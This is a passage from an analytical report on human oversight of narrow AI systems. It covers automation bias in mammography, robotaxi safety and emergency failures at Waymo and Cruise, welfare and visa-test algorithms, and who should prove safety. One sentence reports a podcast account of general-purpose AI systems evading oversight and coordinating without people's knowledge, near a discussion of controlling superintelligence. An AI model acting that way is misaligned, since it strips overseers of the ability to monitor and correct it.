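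Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review, rather than simply remove the person. Walter (2023) similarly argues in a policy brief on the AI Act that human overseers should be used only where they have proved effective at preventing harm. He later said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

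The Dutch childcare-benefits affair supports Green, because the officials who reviewed applications by hand couldn't see the reasons for the model's scores. The Tempe crash also supports him, because Uber accepted weaker automatic braking on the grounds that the car had a human operator.

His argument is weaker where overseers have been shown to catch errors. The Parliament Magazine, for example, mentions child welfare workers who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice. The practical question is then which working conditions make such corrections more likely.

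### What might make oversight work

One option is to have people reach their own judgement before they see the system's output. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants first interpreted X-ray examinations by themselves. Seeing the AI's feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). These losses are much smaller than those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference solely to the order in which people made their judgement and saw the output.

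People who judge a scan before seeing the AI's output can still defer to it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed their ratings after seeing the AI's output. Some had overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, which is a good reason to reconsider. Others trusted the AI more than themselves. Radiologists in the Swedish and German screening studies were also told or encouraged to judge first, but neither study compared this with showing them the AI's opinion at the start.

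A second reviewer helps most if they work independently of the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of false face matches, together they will miss only 9% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 30% if the second always agrees with the first. The line-up in Robert Williams's case added little because the witness relied on the same video as the software. Article 14's requirement to verify matches "separately" will achieve little if both people rely on the same poor image.

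Because real errors are rare, a manager can plant known errors in the normal work and remove them before they affect anyone, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. This gives reviewers something to find and measures how much they miss. If a reviewer catches all of 29 planted errors, the same arithmetic as in the car tests gives 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of similar errors. The experiments with wrong mammogram suggestions show that planted errors can measure automation bias, but not that planting errors keeps people alert for months. The method is also too dangerous for a car on a public road.

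Overseers also need enough time. No operator could reliably have prevented the Tempe crash in the 1.2 seconds after the software recognised the danger. But time alone isn't enough, as the Dutch officials had far longer and still couldn't evaluate the scores. Neither Dratsch and colleagues nor Gaudeul and colleagues varied how much time people had, so their experiments can't show how much extra time would help.

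Overseers' authority to refuse a recommendation also matters. The 13 professionals interviewed after the Joint Research Centre's experiment generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. A legal right to override may therefore have little effect when a manager expects staff to agree with the software. But more freedom to override can also let prejudice in, since participants in the experiment sometimes overrode the fair model to choose the kind of applicant they preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations let people record their reasons for overriding, monitor the results for bias and give people feedback on their decisions.

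Explaining the model's output has helped less. The professionals in that experiment could see how much each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade, but the generic model still influenced them. The Parliament Magazine describes another experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA, the radiology society that published his study. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations.

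After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the monitoring begin to address the problem, but it had no data on how many more errors the operators caught.

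The Parliament Magazine article argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. Such tests could be fairly cheap for systems whose output people review at a desk. Dratsch and colleagues needed only 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms to find a large effect.

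## Where critics and defenders place the main risks

People who disagree about narrow AI are often thinking of different systems. Defenders tend to cite robotaxis and breast screening, where researchers have counted the mistakes that human drivers and radiologists make. The harshest critics tend to cite fraud scores and other tools that officials use on people who can't easily object. Both groups can be right about their own examples, but they still disagree about how much weight to give rare disasters and who should have to prove that a system is safe.

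### What waiting costs

Waymo argues that its cars should be compared with the human drivers they replace. In written testimony for a US Senate hearing in February 2026, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed "10 times fewer serious injury or worse crashes" than human drivers over the same distance. Shepardson (2026), in *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China*, reports that federal agencies were by then investigating the company over a car that had hit a child near a school. Waymo's figures to June 2026 suggest that pedestrians benefit too, with 7 crashes that injured pedestrians compared with 93 expected from human drivers.

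Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected over 271.3 million miles, or about 3.1 fewer per million miles. If these figures are right, suspending the whole service, which covers 4 million miles a week, would lead to about 12 more injury crashes each week, assuming that human drivers drove those miles instead. Nobody would trace those crashes to the suspension, so a regulator is more likely to be blamed for acting too late than for acting too soon.

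Robotaxis still drive too little to save many lives. Waymo's cars drive about 208 million miles a year, and human drivers on similar streets would be in four or five fatal crashes over that distance. A senator told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that nearly 40,000 people die on American roads each year. The claim that delay leads to deaths is therefore mostly about a future in which robotaxis are common, and it assumes that they will still be as safe as they are now.

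Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, thinks the technology could help but rejects the argument about delay. In *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), he told senators that people are dying "because we're careless about road safety generally". Driving in the US is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, and robotaxis don't explain the difference. Zipper (2026) similarly argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes.

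Smith and Zipper are right that governments have other options, but a country can improve its roads and allow robotaxis at the same time. Those options count against robotaxis only if the two compete for money or political attention. The claim in Zipper's title holds for deaths, motorways and companies other than Waymo, but it is hard to defend for Waymo's injury crashes on ordinary city streets.

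Doctors who support AI in breast screening can make a similar case about delay, using evidence from a randomised trial. Swedish radiologists who used AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than those who didn't. At that rate, a programme that screened a million women without AI would leave about 1,400 more cancers undetected at that screening. Some of those cancers may be overdiagnosed, so the figure is not an estimate of deaths. AI also reduces the number of readings radiologists have to do, which matters most where there are too few of them.

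### The abnormal day

Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, the safety researchers who want extra permits for large robotaxi fleets, worry less about ordinary crashes than about emergencies. A car that drives well in normal conditions may fail in an emergency, and every car running the same software may fail with it. After the San Francisco blackout, Koopman told Cyprus Mail that regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't demand some proof that the companies could handle an earthquake. Cummings said the whole point of remote staff was to be there when the software doesn't respond as it should, so by her standard a remote service that falls behind in an emergency has failed at its main job.

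Koopman (2023) had raised the problem of scale earlier, in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*. He told Congress that the promised benefits would arrive only if companies could make the cars safe and reliable "at scale", which he expected to take at least five years and perhaps 25. Waymo's crash record is better than that timetable suggested, but its blackout failure fits his concern, since a fleet of 50 cars would have caused the city little trouble. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expands into at least 15 US cities, its cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared for.

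The federal regulator now shares part of this concern. On 9 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. The technology site Live in the Future reports that he gave them until the end of the month to present solutions but named no standard or penalty. ZURB's *NHTSA to robotaxi makers* quotes him saying that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases". If he is right, companies can't excuse these failures as bad luck, and regulators can test for them without waiting for an earthquake.

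Some of the burden falls on public services. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation in which San Francisco officials said that police often have to help with stalled robotaxis. Waymo's staff also ask for welfare checks on passengers who don't get out, some of whom are drunk and asleep. City leaders in Austin said the cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March.

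Waymo told CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides and that it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half. Some of these calls may be an acceptable burden on emergency services because they involve drunk passengers who took a robotaxi instead of driving home, but blocking an ambulance has no such benefit.

### Tools that never worked

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that supporters and critics of AI both tend to assume that deployed systems do what their makers claim. In their view, a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks and shouldn't be on the market. They sorted 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021, mostly found through the AIAAIC Repository, into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures that emerge after deployment, and false or misleading claims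 about what a product can do.

The category of impossible tasks is the most radical part of the argument, because engineering could not fix a system built for such a task. Software can't tell from a person's face whether they are a criminal, since nothing plausibly connects the two. Raji and colleagues say much the same of many tools that predict crime, arguing that accurate data on when and where crimes occur will never exist because police records depend on which crimes people report and where officers patrol. This second claim is more debatable, since flawed records might still support useful forecasts of crimes that victims nearly always report, such as car theft.

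One of their cases concerns English tests that foreign students took for British visas. After the BBC uncovered organised cheating in 2014, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for somebody else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results, but it began cancelling the visas of people whose tests ETS had classified as "invalid".

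Experts' estimates of the software's error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the "invalid" results, between about 340 and 10,000 of them were wrong. Of the 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, though only some did so by disproving the accusation.

Raji and colleagues class the lack of a working appeals process as a missing safety feature. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Idaho, a formula drastically cut some disabled people's assistance under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The state called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure. Its developers had discarded two thirds of their records because of errors but still used the rest. Officials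 who reviewed appeals said that questioning the result was beyond their authority and expertise.

The researchers set out to collect failures, so these cases show that broken tools reach the public, but not that most tools are broken. Audits have found some broken tools, such as Epic's first sepsis model, and some that raise few false alerts, such as London's face matcher.

### Predicting what people will do

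In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool like electricity. They argue that AI's benefits and dangers come more from how organisations use it than from the technology itself.

Some critics single out "predictive optimisation", which uses machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour or outcomes and make decisions about them. They have listed about 50 such uses, including predictions of crime and child maltreatment. Most rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods, so the harm can't be blamed on advanced AI.

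Predictions about people's futures are also harder to check than most other outputs. A biopsy can show whether an AI system read a mammogram correctly, but if a court keeps a man in jail because of his risk score, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime if released.

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about systems whose failures are easy to see. They note that Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the robotaxi market, while Cruise closed and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety was part of the reason, because regulators could revoke a company's licence. That incentive is plausible, but three or four companies are too few to establish that safety affected the outcome, and General Motors gave cost and competition as its reasons for abandoning Cruise's robotaxis.

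They contrast cars with social media, where researchers can't easily trace a harm to a product and companies have arguably neglected safety. By that reasoning, welfare scores are closer to social media than to cars, because the people scored may never learn that software was involved and can't take their claims to a different tax office.

### Are narrow systems the controllable kind?

Some people who fear general AI see narrow systems as the safe alternative. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, for example, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) against building AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors. He would instead build "Tool AI", which includes narrow systems such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

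Aguirre accepts that tools can be dangerous. The chapter *Engineering the future* compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger, and warns that systems with two of the three properties carry more risk and need "major efforts to manage". A robotaxi seems to be one of these, since it is autonomous and capable but narrow. Aguirre wants autonomous systems to come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Waymo can offer something close to that for injury crashes on city streets, but not for entering motorway construction zones.

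Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that narrow systems could deliver the economic benefits of AI and cure specific diseases without general superintelligence. His main reason, given in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, is that people get a second chance after a narrow system fails. Someone whose account is hacked gets a new password and credit card, but Yampolskiy doubts that humanity would recover from an uncontrolled superintelligence.

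The contrast holds for the worst possible outcome but not for controllability in general. A narrow system's errors mostly stay within its task, and no system in this record worked against the people trying to stop it. The Great Simplification's *Ep 233*, however, describes a recent incident in which general-purpose AI systems evaded oversight and coordinated without people's knowledge. But people have also failed to control narrow systems in time. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian before anyone could intervene, and the Dutch benefits model ran for seven years although officials could have switched it off. Society's second chance after such a failure also doesn't undo the harm to the victim. Yampolskiy's own *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies normal accident theory to AI. The theory holds that complex and tightly linked systems will sometimes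 fail in ways nobody foresaw.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of general AI systems as well as narrow ones, and they call catastrophic misalignment (AI acting disastrously against its developers' intent) a speculative risk. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they acknowledge that many readers accept their economic argument but not their views on safety.

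### Which harms count

Waymo's defenders count crashes and injuries, while city officials also count blocked fire engines and hours spent on the phone. Better data would narrow this disagreement, though no calculation can fully resolve it. Cities could record how long each robotaxi delayed an emergency vehicle and do the same for human drivers, who also double-park and block junctions. The complaint about robotaxis would be much weaker if human drivers caused as much delay per mile. But if robotaxis caused far more, and patients died as a result, Waymo could no longer rely on its crash rate alone.

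Maxwell writes that Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report near misses too, but that the bill failed. Those reports could have shown whether illegal passes and swerves like those in social media videos are common.

### The average and the worst case

Injury counts alone favor the defenders by a wide margin. At its current mileage and crash rate, Waymo avoids about 650 injury crashes a year. To cancel that benefit, a fleet-wide failure would have to cause that many every year, or about one for every seven of Waymo's roughly 4,500 cars.

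In Koopman's earthquake scenario, though, hundreds of stopped cars could keep ambulances from reaching people under collapsed buildings even if none of the cars crashed. Waymo's mileage so far is weak evidence of how likely that is. Officials could get better evidence from an independent exercise that simulated a sudden loss of traffic lights and phone connections across a city, with the real number of remote staff on duty, and timed how long the streets took to clear. Koopman and Cummings should find a good result more reassuring than another 100 million ordinary miles, but even people who trust the crash statistics should worry if the streets cleared slowly.

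### One fault in 3,000 cars

A shared fault can be worse than separate mistakes even if the average number of failures is the same. Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 1% chance of stalling on any given day. If the cars stall independently, about 30 will stall each day, and the number will almost always be between 14 and 46. If a software fault instead stalls all 3,000 on one day in a hundred, the average is still 30 a day. A city that can tow 46 cars a day will almost always cope with the independent stalls, but it won't cope with 3,000 at once.

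Narayanan and Kapoor argue that products built on the same AI model can all inherit the same weakness, much as computers running Windows once shared flaws that let worms spread. Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals used, is a similar case.

Defenders can reply that when software is shared, a correction can also reach every system that runs it. Some faults returned after Waymo's recalls, which weakens that reply. It would be much stronger if corrected faults stayed corrected for several years.

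### Who pays for the mistakes

In breast screening, the women who risk a false alarm may also benefit from an earlier diagnosis. With robotaxis, the people at risk don't always benefit. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with robotaxis, but they seem to gain from fewer crashes. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, the person waiting for it gains nothing from the passenger's cheap or pleasant ride.

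Fraud detection divides benefits and harms most unevenly, since the agency saves money while honest claimants lose time, income or their homes. Raji and colleagues describe an Indiana governor who persisted with automated welfare decisions after denials rose by 54%, though the rise alone doesn't show how many denials were wrong. An agency could answer its critics by publishing how many honest people it flags, how quickly it clears them and whether it keeps paying them in the meantime. Without those figures, its claims about recovered money are a poor defence.

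### Who has to prove that a system is safe

American regulators have often let companies deploy first and intervened when something went wrong. This can leave officials with only drastic options. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders in August 2023, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke the company's permit, according to a California State Assembly document. The DMV and Cruise instead agreed to a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet, less than two months before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

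Koopman wants proof of readiness before a fleet grows. Raji and colleagues would also use existing consumer law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading product claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive, which pressures companies to have evidence for what they advertise. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) start earlier, by asking whether the prediction is a legitimate task.

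Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anybody can identify most risks before deployment. They prefer resilience, which includes early warnings, mandatory reports of harm and ways to limit the damage. Their doubt is reasonable for robotaxis, because measuring a death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

The argument for quick deployment is much weaker for a fraud score or a sepsis alert. Before such a system affects anyone, an agency can run it silently for months, without acting on its output, and compare that output with the results of investigating a random sample of people. The case for demanding proof first is therefore strongest where a test is easy to run and the people affected can't opt out. Supporters of quick deployment could weaken that case by showing that silent tests miss the faults that later do harm.
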